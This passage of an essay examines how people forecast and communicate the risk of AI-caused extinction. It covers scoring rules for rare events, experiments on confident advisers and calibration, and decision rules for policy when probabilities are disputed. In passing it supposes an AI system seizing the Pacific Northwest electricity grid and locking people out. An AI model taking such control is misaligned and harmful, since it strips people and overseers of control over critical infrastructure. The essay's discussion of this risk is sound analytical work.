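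Alexander writes that AI will presumably stop improving at some point, but that nobody has a good argument that it will stop now, or just below human ability. In the meantime, he concludes, it is sensible to assume that each generation will be better than the last. This is the same trend rule that beat Tetlock's experts and the tournament's forecasters.

Pinker's record is harder to score than it looks, because he gave no probabilities and "I doubt" could mean 5% or 40%. Tetlock complains that pundits protect themselves with such vague wording and so "can often be wrong, but never in error". Pinker deserves some credit for admitting an error that he could have argued away. An opponent selected these examples, so a fair test would need all of Pinker's predictions about AI, along with all of Alexander's.

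Even a complete list of failures would affect only part of Pinker's case. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The improvement since GPT-3 is a reason to doubt anyone who concludes from this that AI will stay below human level. It is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable AI would want power, because a model can learn to count trophies without wanting power.

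### Does forecasting skill transfer?

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team picked out the top 2% of its forecasters after the first year, and they again did far better than average in the second, so their success was not just luck. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, and that the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. Someone could therefore have become a superforecaster without showing that they could tell a 1% risk from a one in a million risk.

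*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says that superforecasting skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to others. In their essay on Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because forecasting elections requires a different kind of knowledge.

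Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones. They think a person's record of predicting when AI would reach certain levels of performance is evidence about that person's next prediction of the same kind. But it still matters what the milestone measures. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. They don't think such exams show even whether AI can replace workers.

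### How long it takes to catch an exaggerator

Another problem would remain even if skill transferred perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If an event has a one in a million chance, G overestimates it 10,000-fold.

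Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer about a trillion questions before F had a 95% chance of the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the number is about a hundred million.

We can see where these numbers come from by writing ε for G's minimum, here 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, which happens in a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (ε − *p*)², which averages ε²/3. Over all questions, F's average advantage is therefore

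ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3

or about 0.0000003 per question. Meanwhile, luck moves the average score over *N* questions by roughly √(0.1/*N*). For an advantage of about ε³ to stand out from the luck, *N* has to be around 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion. On the logarithmic score F's advantage is about ε²/4, so *N* has to be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. These are rough figures that ignore constant factors. Including them gives about two trillion and two billion, which makes the problem look even worse.

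This result depends on two assumptions. One is that F and G answer different questions, so one may be lucky when the other isn't. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores whenever the true probability was above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough on either score. That is still more than any person will answer, but far fewer than a trillion.

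The other assumption is that the questions cover the whole range of probabilities, so that 99 out of 100 have nothing to do with the dispute. Suppose we instead score G only on rare events. G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right every time, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true probabilities were one in a million, almost certainly none of the events would happen. So if none happened across 300 suitable questions, we would have good reason to think that G, who never went below 1%, exaggerates. The same test would take 29 questions for someone who never went below 10%, and about 3,000 for someone who never went below 0.1%.

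Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a habit of overestimating such risks "simply empirically undetectable". The habit is hard to detect in an ordinary track record, but an insurer or aviation regulator could detect it quite easily by asking forecasters about enough rare accidents. The same could be true of AI accidents that kill a few dozen people, if forecasters made separate predictions for many companies and years. The events would have to be fairly independent, since 300 accidents that all depend on one faulty model are closer to a single test.

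Underestimates are easier to catch. If an event happens after G gave it 1% and someone else gave it one in a million, the event favours G by 10,000 to one. Anyone who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, but they concede in a footnote that the scoring rule rewards reporting the average. Under that rule, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That is 5,000 times the lower figure, so an honest average can look like exaggeration to anyone who is sure the lower figure is correct.

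None of this gives us a way to check a forecast of extinction. Someone who gave each of 300 different ways for humanity to die out by 2040 an independent 1% chance would be predicting a 95% chance of extinction overall. Humanity's survival would be strong evidence against that person's forecasts, but very little evidence against someone who had given 1% to AI and almost nothing to the other 299.

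## Experiments on how listeners take confident predictions

Listeners who can't check a p(doom) against any record have to judge it partly by how confident the speaker sounds. That would work well if people were confident only when they had good reason to be. In experiments, psychologists have compared speakers' confidence with their accuracy and asked listeners whom they would believe.

### How sure people are, and how often they are right

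Suppose someone asks you for a range that you are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. If you judge your own knowledge well, about nine in ten of your ranges on many such questions will contain the truth. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, cite earlier experiments in which fewer than half did. They call this excessive certainty overprecision and separate it from two other kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people.

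Moore and Healy measured all three together by giving 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the students put a probability on every possible score, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for these guesses under a proper scoring rule, so they could expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believed. The table shows their beliefs after taking a quiz but before seeing the answers. The last column compares the lead they thought they had over the other person with their real lead.

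| Quiz | Average score | Score they believed they had | Error about own score | Error about their lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores and still thought that other people had done better than they really had by comparison. Moore and Healy explain this without supposing any vanity. A student has only a rough impression of how she did, so her best guess lies between that impression and the score she expected beforehand:

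estimated score = *α* × expected score + (1 − *α*) × impression

The less she knows, the larger *α* should be. Say she expected 5 and has the impression that she got 1. With an *α* of 0.25 for herself, she guesses 2. She knows less about the other student, so she might use an *α* of 0.5 and guess 3. If both scored 1, she has overestimated herself by a point and wrongly placed herself a point behind the other student.

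Overprecision appeared on both easy and hard quizzes, without this reversal. The ranges to which students gave about 90% probability contained the real score only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before the quiz, when they had little to go on, and 86% straight afterwards. Students with narrower ranges did tend to be closer to the truth. The correlation between the width of the range and the size of the error was 0.54 for their own scores and 0.23 for the other person's. Listeners therefore have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, but less reason when the speaker knows less about the subject.

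If errors follow a bell curve, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time needs ranges about 2.4 times as wide. A forecaster with that record who is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive between 2030 and 2040 would have to allow for about 24 years instead of ten. The factor would be about 1.5 for the students in the experiment, but nobody knows the right one for forecasts about AI.

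A p(doom) concerns a yes-or-no event, so there is no range to widen, and it is overprecise when it is too close to 0 or 100%. This is a reason to distrust both 99.99% and one in a million, but much less of a reason to distrust 10%. The research also doesn't show whether small probabilities are too high or too low. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people *over*estimated unlikely dangers, such as dying within the coming year or getting hurt in a terrorist attack. Someone whose p(doom) is 1% could be too sure of survival or could be overestimating a tiny risk, and both errors are common.

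The students entered their answers into a computer, so they had no listener to impress. Advisers do have a listener, and Van Zant (2021) points out that they may depart from what they privately think because of what that listener would prefer or because they have to simplify. According to Gaertig and Simmons (2023), some may knowingly sound surer than they are because they believe admitting uncertainty would count against them. An AI researcher could depart from a private estimate in either direction, giving the public a round, alarming number or investors a reassuring one.

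### Two advisers who pick the same stocks

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities roughly matched how often he was right, while the other's were more extreme. According to Wake Forest University's press release about the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 stocks and both advisers called the same number correctly. Two-thirds of the students would still rather have hired the overconfident one.

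A hypothetical example shows what they were giving up. Suppose both advisers pick the right direction for 17 of the 24 stocks, but one is always 90% sure and the other always 70%. The confident adviser's average Brier penalty is 0.24, and the cautious adviser's is 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would get 0.25. Overstating his confidence makes the first adviser more attractive to clients, but it loses most of the value of his skill at picking stocks.

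The students thought the confident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, they also thought he had made more correct calls, although he hadn't. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that the more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

The setting may have helped the confident adviser. A stock either rises or it doesn't, so whenever it rises, a forecast of 90% is closer to the outcome than one of 70%. Keeping count over 24 stocks is also hard, and it is easier to remember who sounded sure. Extinction is a yes-or-no question too. If AI killed everyone, a person who had said 99% would have been closer than one who had said 0.01%, and if it didn't, the reverse would be true, regardless of how good their reasons were. A third person who had said 10% would not be the closest of the three in either case.

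If television producers choose their guests in the same way, that would help explain Tetlock's finding about famous experts.

### After a mistake comes to light

Experiments on witnesses seem to give the opposite result. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge testimony from witnesses who differed in confidence. In one of their two experiments, described by the British Psychological Society, the testimony was about a car accident, and people at first found the confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident. After that, the unconfident witness, who hadn't claimed to be sure of what she got wrong, seemed more credible to them.

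MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up with two experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses. Whom people believed depended on calibration, meaning whether a witness was sure when right and unsure when wrong, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone. People assume that a speaker's confidence is justified until they have evidence against it.

Pinker's doubts about language models may be an example. He probably lost less credibility by saying "I doubt" than he would have by saying "it won't". By the same rule, somebody who is 99% sure of doom would lose credibility if they had been equally sure of things about AI that turned out false. But listeners can apply the rule only to claims that have an outcome, and only if they hear about the failures. Harford tells of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised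 the forecasts that came true. Someone who guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions will get about ten right, and can advertise only those.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, investigated why the stock-picking and witness experiments disagreed. They suspected that the results depended on how easily people could see who had been wrong. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, they received advice from someone they believed had seen the stranger's whole body, and they could then change their answer. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100.

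The researchers varied the adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the right ten-pound band, while inaccurate ones were off by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight each time. For the last five, all the advisers were right but gave no confidence level, and participants got no feedback. This let the researchers see how much influence each adviser had kept. Because the advisers were estimating weights, they could be close to the truth and still unsure, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question.

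With such clear feedback, confidence helped accurate advisers, but people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. This matches the witness experiments. In a second study, Sah and colleagues withheld the feedback or made people pay for it. Confident advisers were then influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying information about the adviser's performance, so they were least likely to check the advisers whose overconfidence could do the most harm.

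Forecasts of extinction resemble the second study much more than the first. Listeners can't learn the outcome in time to judge the forecaster, and checking a speaker's record on nearer-term questions takes hours of work that hardly any listener will do. If the result carries over, we should expect the most confident speakers on both sides to have more influence than their accuracy deserves. That is still a guess, because people choosing between views on AI have heard arguments and know something about the speakers, while the participants had only a number to go on and cared little how much the strangers weighed.

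### Uncertain advice that people like

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) gives good evidence that forecasters can say how unsure they are and still be listened to. In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or for calling one result more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

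Gaertig and Simmons distinguish between an uncertain adviser and uncertain advice. "I really don't know, maybe 60%?" and "The chance is 60%" contain the same forecast, but the first makes the speaker sound ignorant. On this account, Hinton made his 10% less convincing to listeners when he said in the same answer that nobody knows how to estimate the odds, though the admission was honest and useful.

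The result is hard to reconcile with the stock-picking experiments, in which both advisers gave probabilities and people still preferred the more extreme one. Perhaps people distrust a flat prediction about something obviously uncertain, but prefer 90% to 70% when an adviser gives a percentage. If so, forecasters can give probabilities without losing trust, but might still lose it if those probabilities are moderate.

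Listeners also differ in how they respond to confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little room for doubt. Price and Stone's earlier work points the other way. In their third experiment, students who enjoy effortful thinking favoured the overconfident adviser more than other students did. The difference may arise because enjoying hard thought isn't quite the same as stopping to question a first impression. Until someone tests both traits together, it would be rash to assume that a thoughtful audience is safe from the confidence heuristic.

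Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues studied trust more directly in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). Their five experiments had 5,780 participants and included a field experiment on the BBC News website. People read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, with or without a statement that it was uncertain. Those who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

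This is encouraging for people like Irving, who could have given the Express only the range "10% to 90%". But van der Bles and colleagues tested uncertainty about existing facts, which statisticians can measure. Readers may react quite differently to such a wide range on a matter where no measurement exists, and many may take it to mean only "not sure".

### Do numbers mislead?

Governments have argued for decades about whether intelligence reports should state probabilities as numbers. Many analysts prefer words such as "likely" because they fear that a percentage would look more scientific than it is and push leaders into rash decisions. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing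 to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information.

When the researchers asked professionals to make their own estimates, putting a figure on a judgment magnified overconfidence, especially among the people whose judgments were worst. Numbers thus seemed to make speakers less careful, even though they made listeners more careful. Friedman and colleagues thought that training might correct the speakers' error. But training needs feedback, and Moore and Healy's students didn't become steadily better at estimating their scores over 18 rounds even though they got the correct answers after every quiz.

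A minister who avoids risky action might refuse to let companies build superintelligence, or might refuse to impose an expensive ban, so it's unclear what greater caution would mean for AI. The professionals' wish for more information is easier to apply to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against p(doom) estimates in an essay on Normal Tech. They accuse people who cite p(doom) of laundering speculation by turning it into figures. Probabilities usually come from a sound method, they argue, so people have learned to take a quantified risk more seriously than one described in words, even when the number is a guess. The experiment on security professionals doesn't refute this, because it measured what people were willing to do. A listener could become more careful and still think the estimate more solid than it is.

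A ruder post on Talking Points Memo about the autumn's warnings compares the exchange of extinction percentages to a late-night session in a student dormitory, where people put probabilities on things they have no framework for. It also ties the habit to Silicon Valley investors, who fund ten groups of clever people in their twenties because one of them might succeed. The hint about youth is a weak argument. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that young people may take more risks simply because they tolerate risk better, and that the popular image of their overconfidence has little to do with whether they are too sure of being right. The post makes a better point when it suggests discussing events we can picture, such as an AI system seizing control of the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone else out. Grid experts could explain how that might happen and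 what would stop it.

Harford has a similar worry, and recalls planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of the total wouldn't have helped them foresee laptops and games consoles. In the same way, two people who compare estimates of 10% and 30% may never say how they think the disaster would happen. Yet Harford also gives an example of the vague wording that Tetlock complained of in pundits. The prediction that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" has no deadline and doesn't define a crisis.

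The charge of laundering also applies to words. "A real possibility of extinction" is no better supported than "10%", and it is as vague as the "very unlikely" in Alexander's Mars example. Judging from these experiments, stating a number seems to be less of a problem than not saying where it came from, since listeners then make their own assumptions about its source.

### An optimist at 15%

In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that her p(doom) was 15% and described this as an optimist's answer. On almost any other subject, a senior official would probably not call a 15% chance of catastrophe optimistic.

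In that year's AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 5%, a third of Khan's figure, though the mean was about 16%. Someone who heard her might well conclude that the experts' figure was much higher than hers. The word "optimist" may have misled listeners more than the number did, because it implied that 15% was low compared with other estimates, when the typical researcher's was lower. Khan is a lawyer and didn't claim to have calculated anything. Her answer was mostly evidence of what number sounded normal in the conversations around her.

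Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which they gave people different p(doom) figures, or the same warning with and without a figure, and measured what those people came to believe or support, so we don't know what effect such figures have had. The nearest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the public's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously with the format of the question. People whose estimates change this easily might be swayed by a number from an authority, but they might also forget it by the next day.

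Experiments suggest that the confidence heuristic extends to chatbots. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated how often a language model's answers were right when the model explained them in its usual style. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty brought users' estimates closer to its actual accuracy. The researchers could tell that the trust was excessive because the questions had known answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds of extinction will get an equally fluent reply but has no known answer to check it against.

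### Ngo's two norms

Some disagreement over confident predictions may come from misunderstanding what speakers mean to report. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described this problem in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023), after a long and frustrating debate with Yudkowsky. Under what he calls inside view norms, you report what your own picture of the world implies, without adjusting for flaws in it that you can't identify. Under Knightian norms, you make that adjustment first. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still give it a 10% or 30% chance, because imagination is a poor guide to the subject.

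Ngo prefers the second habit for subjects like this, where unawareness is a serious problem. He suggests that if you had asked someone 200 years ago which science would be moving fastest in 2023, they would almost certainly not have thought of computer science.

People misunderstand each other when the speaker follows one norm and the listener assumes the other. In Ngo's example, the speaker gives AI catastrophe a 90% chance, meaning that they see hardly any way for humanity to survive. The listener thinks the speaker is claiming to have allowed for everything unforeseen, and answers that nobody can predict the future that well. They spend the rest of the conversation arguing about what anybody can know, and never discuss the reasons for expecting catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky, and that most people have less patience with Yudkowsky than he had.

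The adjustment works like Ord and colleagues' correction for a flawed argument, and it can easily be larger than the disagreement about AI. Two people might share a picture of the world that implies a 90% risk, and both think it has an even chance of being badly wrong. One may report 90%, while the other assumes a 10% risk if the picture is wrong and reports 50%. Several readers of Ngo's post objected that the risk needn't be low if the picture is wrong. One is more pessimistic because it is hard to predict how advanced AI will develop, and something whose basic features we can't foresee must be difficult to control. If the risk is 60% when the picture is wrong, the second person's estimate falls only to 75%.

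Ngo also admits that people who make the adjustment often do it inconsistently. They might put 30% on doom, 5% on survival and 65% on not knowing, much like one of Lohn's triplets. When asked for a single number, they tend to count the 65% against whichever side they think has to prove its case. With the same beliefs, someone who thinks the pessimists have to prove theirs will report a 30% chance of doom, while someone who wants proof of safety will report a 95% chance, because they count only the 5% as survival.

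Ngo advises speakers to describe their reasoning before making claims about the world. "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive" is better than "we're all going to die", because listeners can ask what those ways are, even if some would translate the sentence into 10% and others into 90%. A speaker who gives a number should say whether it allows for unknown flaws. Ngo thinks this would make the rhetoric only a little less forceful. The experiments on advisers suggest that the loss could be larger where listeners have no feedback, but that a speaker can reduce it by stating the uncertainty plainly and not sounding lost.

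One reader doubted that changes in wording could help, because many of the disputes really are about how much anyone can know. Another proposed that speakers name the conditions under which their forecast would fail. For example, a speaker might say they are 90% confident that everyone would die *if* a company built AI that could coordinate research a tenth as well as people do, and add that the forecast depends on such systems being cheap enough to run in large numbers. Engineers can argue about running costs without first agreeing on how much anyone can know about the future.

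## Rules for choosing when the probability is disputed

Governments can't wait for people to agree on the odds before deciding whether companies may keep building more capable AI, because allowing it in the meantime is also a decision. Some people argue that if nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody has good grounds for stopping it.

### From "nobody knows" to "carry on"

The best-known version of this argument is *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), by the economist Tyler Cowen. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. He expects AI's effects to be just as hard to foresee and concludes, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response." On this view, extinction is a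 distant possibility, like every other future people try to imagine.

Cowen also thinks that long arguments about the future tend to become more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how something could destroy a society than how countless adjustments would hold it together. People who keep arguing will therefore find disaster more and more convincing, whether or not it is likely.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would find that reassuring. He argues that someone who listed 100 things the aliens might want, from buying uranium to spreading their religion, and gave each a 1% chance would be misusing the principle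 of indifference.

Alexander is right about the fallacy, but he doesn't answer the best part of Cowen's argument. Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replies that we can't stay on the ground. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. A country that holds back will still face upheavals, but without AI's help, and may leave China to build the technology. He therefore recommends going ahead, though he also supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

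Cowen's argument compares two uncertain futures, as any sensible argument about AI must, but agnosticism about AI's effects gives no reason to prefer either one. If nobody can foresee those effects, nobody can foresee that the benefits will outweigh the harm, yet Cowen is fairly confident that they will. Many different scenarios could end in extinction, just as ice, engine failure or a tired pilot can each cause a plane crash. Each scenario may be unlikely even if their combined probability is not small.

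### Which outcome is the default

How we should respond to ignorance depends on what usually happens when people don't know what they are doing. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts aviation with programming. Airliners crash only when several things go wrong together, so success is the default. A new program usually fails on its first run, and after the programmer fixes one bug, the next is enough to crash it again. If a security engineer thinks a company's software is almost certainly unsafe, being told that she doesn't fully understand it should not reassure her.

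This affects how far a very high p(doom) should fall once we allow that the argument for it may be flawed. In the post's example, possible good surprises, such as strict regulation or faster progress in safety research, lower p(doom) only from 99% to 90%, because most surprises in a poorly understood field would be bad.

Readers objected that failure is the default only if one already accepts a particular theory, in which a mistake produces a superintelligence with hostile goals. One compared superintelligence to an enormous bomb made from a chemical that so far exists only in theory. Not knowing how to defuse a real one would be alarming, but we may also doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would explode. In the same way, doubts about whether superintelligence is possible lower our estimate of the risk, while doubts about how to control one raise it. Most people have both kinds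 of doubt, so "nobody knows" doesn't by itself favour either side.

### The break-even probability

For the minister who could buy certain protection, the probability at which it was worth paying was the cost divided by the loss. Most policies would remove only part of the risk, so the general formula is

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 years of the world's output, and a policy would halve the risk. The policy is worth adopting at any probability above 0.2% if it costs a tenth of a year's output, but only above 4% if it costs two years' output.

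In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.38% chance and the AI experts gave it 3%. The concerned group in the later study gave existential catastrophe a 25% chance. If we treat these as estimates of the same event, only the concerned group should support the expensive policy, but all three should support the cheap one, so they could agree on it without settling their argument about p(doom).

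However, the share of the risk that a policy removes is as uncertain as the risk itself, and it matters just as much:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even if the policy costs 0.1 years of output | Break-even if it costs 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | Never worth it |

If the cheap policy removes only a tenth of the risk, the superforecasters should oppose it. A policy might even increase the risk, for example if careful companies obey a limit and a careless one overtakes them. A high p(doom) would then be a reason against the policy. People who publish a p(doom) seldom estimate how much any particular measure would lower it, although a government needs both numbers.

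### How much Jones would spend

Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to a whole budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. He counts only people who are already alive, so the result doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

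In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, and further spending would achieve less and less. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year until the danger has passed. At a risk of 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3%, and at 0.1%, it falls to zero.

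If each of the three estimates above is treated as the risk over the next ten years, Jones's equation gives a budget of about 5% of output for a risk of 0.38%, 27% for 3% and 48% for 25%. The highest risk estimate is 66 times the lowest, but the highest budget is only about nine times the lowest. Spending is not worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.24%.

The weakest assumption is again how effective the spending would be. If it were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best plan for a 1% risk would be to spend nothing. He has no data on this, so he ran ten million simulations in which he treated all values within wide ranges as equally likely. In 65% of them, the best plan was to spend at least 1% of output, and in 33% it was to spend nothing. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are better evidence that large budgets could be justified than that they probably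 are.

He also compares AI with Covid, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. But he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

In the earlier paper *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked whether to use dangerous AI at all. Stanford's business school describes an example in which AI brings extraordinary growth but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, which adds up to a risk of about one in three over 40 years. People would accept that risk in return for becoming 50 times richer if each doubling of their income added the same amount of happiness. If each doubling added less as they got richer, which is the more usual assumption, people would accept much less risk unless AI also helped them live longer. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree about whether to continue because they value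 wealth differently.

### Rules that don't need a single probability

Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for people who can't or won't settle on a probability. A simple choice shows how the rules differ. Its outcomes are scored from 0, for a catastrophe, to 100, for a future in which people quickly get all the benefits of AI.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
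| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 90 | 60 |

Slowing down scores ten points lower than continuing if AI is safe, and 60 points higher if it is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected value is 100 − 100*p* for continuing and 90 − 30*p* for slowing down. The two are equal when *p* is 1/7, or about 14%.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far the result falls short of what the best choice would have achieved. Continuing could lead to a regret of 60 points, and slowing down to at most 10. Slowing down is therefore the choice under both rules, whatever the probability.

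Other rules use a range of probabilities. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a theoretical basis to maxmin expected utility, the rule that rescued ranges from Elga's two bets by choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested in 1951 that people could mix the worst case with the best, giving the worst a weight that reflects how cautious they are. For a range of 0.4% to 25%, the results are:

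| Rule | Continue | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 3% | 97.0 | 89.1 | Continue |
| Expected value at 25% | 75.0 | 82.5 | Slow down |
| Maximin | 0 | 60 | Slow down |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 60 | 10 | Slow down |
| Maxmin expected utility | 75.0 | 82.5 | Slow down |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.5 on the worst case | 87.3 | 86.2 | Continue |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.7 on the worst case | 82.4 | 84.7 | Slow down |

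The Hurwicz rule switches to slowing down when the worst case has a weight of more than about 0.56.

In this example, applying a rule that uses a range is much like choosing a single probability. People who can't agree on a probability have to agree on how cautious to be instead. Maxmin expected utility gives the same answer as assuming a probability of 25%, because both options do worst when the danger is greatest. A Hurwicz weight of 0.56 gives the same answer as assuming 14%, the threshold we started with.

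They also have to agree on the range of estimates. If the highest were 10% instead of 25%, continuing would win under maxmin expected utility, by 90 points to 87. One respected pessimist could therefore decide the policy by joining the panel, and a chairman who wanted to continue could leave that person out.

Maximin avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities, but this can make it far too cautious. Suppose that slowing down would lead to misery, with a score of 1 whether AI is dangerous or not. Someone following maximin would still slow down, because 1 is better than the 0 for a catastrophe. Someone maximising expected value would slow down only if the chance of catastrophe were above 99%.

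Minimax regret would favour continuing in that case, which seems right, but its choice can change when someone adds an option that it rejects. Suppose someone adds a reckless crash programme to the original example, scoring 180 if AI is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. The maximum regret is then 80 points for continuing, 90 for slowing down and 160 for the crash programme, so the rule switches from slowing down to continuing. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing options that nobody would ever take.

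### When delay has its own catastrophe

The precautionary principle resembles these cautious rules and has had more influence on law. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This contradicts the safe uncertainty fallacy, and few people would object to it. But we need something like the break-even formula to tell which measures are cost-effective.

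A strict version of the precautionary principle bans an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, discussed in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

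The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including the ban it seems to require, because regulation also has risks and nobody can show that it is safe. Delaying AI, for example, might let people die of diseases it could have cured. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) includes an interview summary that gives Cowen's view that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain. If such a state became permanent, that could itself be an existential catastrophe.

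To apply Sunstein's point to the example, suppose there is some chance that AI is safe and that, without it, a future pandemic will kill everyone. In that case, continuing scores 100 and slowing down scores 0. Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin doesn't favor either. Minimax regret now favors continuing, because slowing down could fall short by 100 points. This holds even if the chance of the pandemic is only one in a billion, so the answer can change whenever someone thinks of another disaster.

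Expected value handles the new disaster more sensibly. If the pandemic has probability *q*, slowing down is better when

*p* > 1/7 + (9/7)*q*

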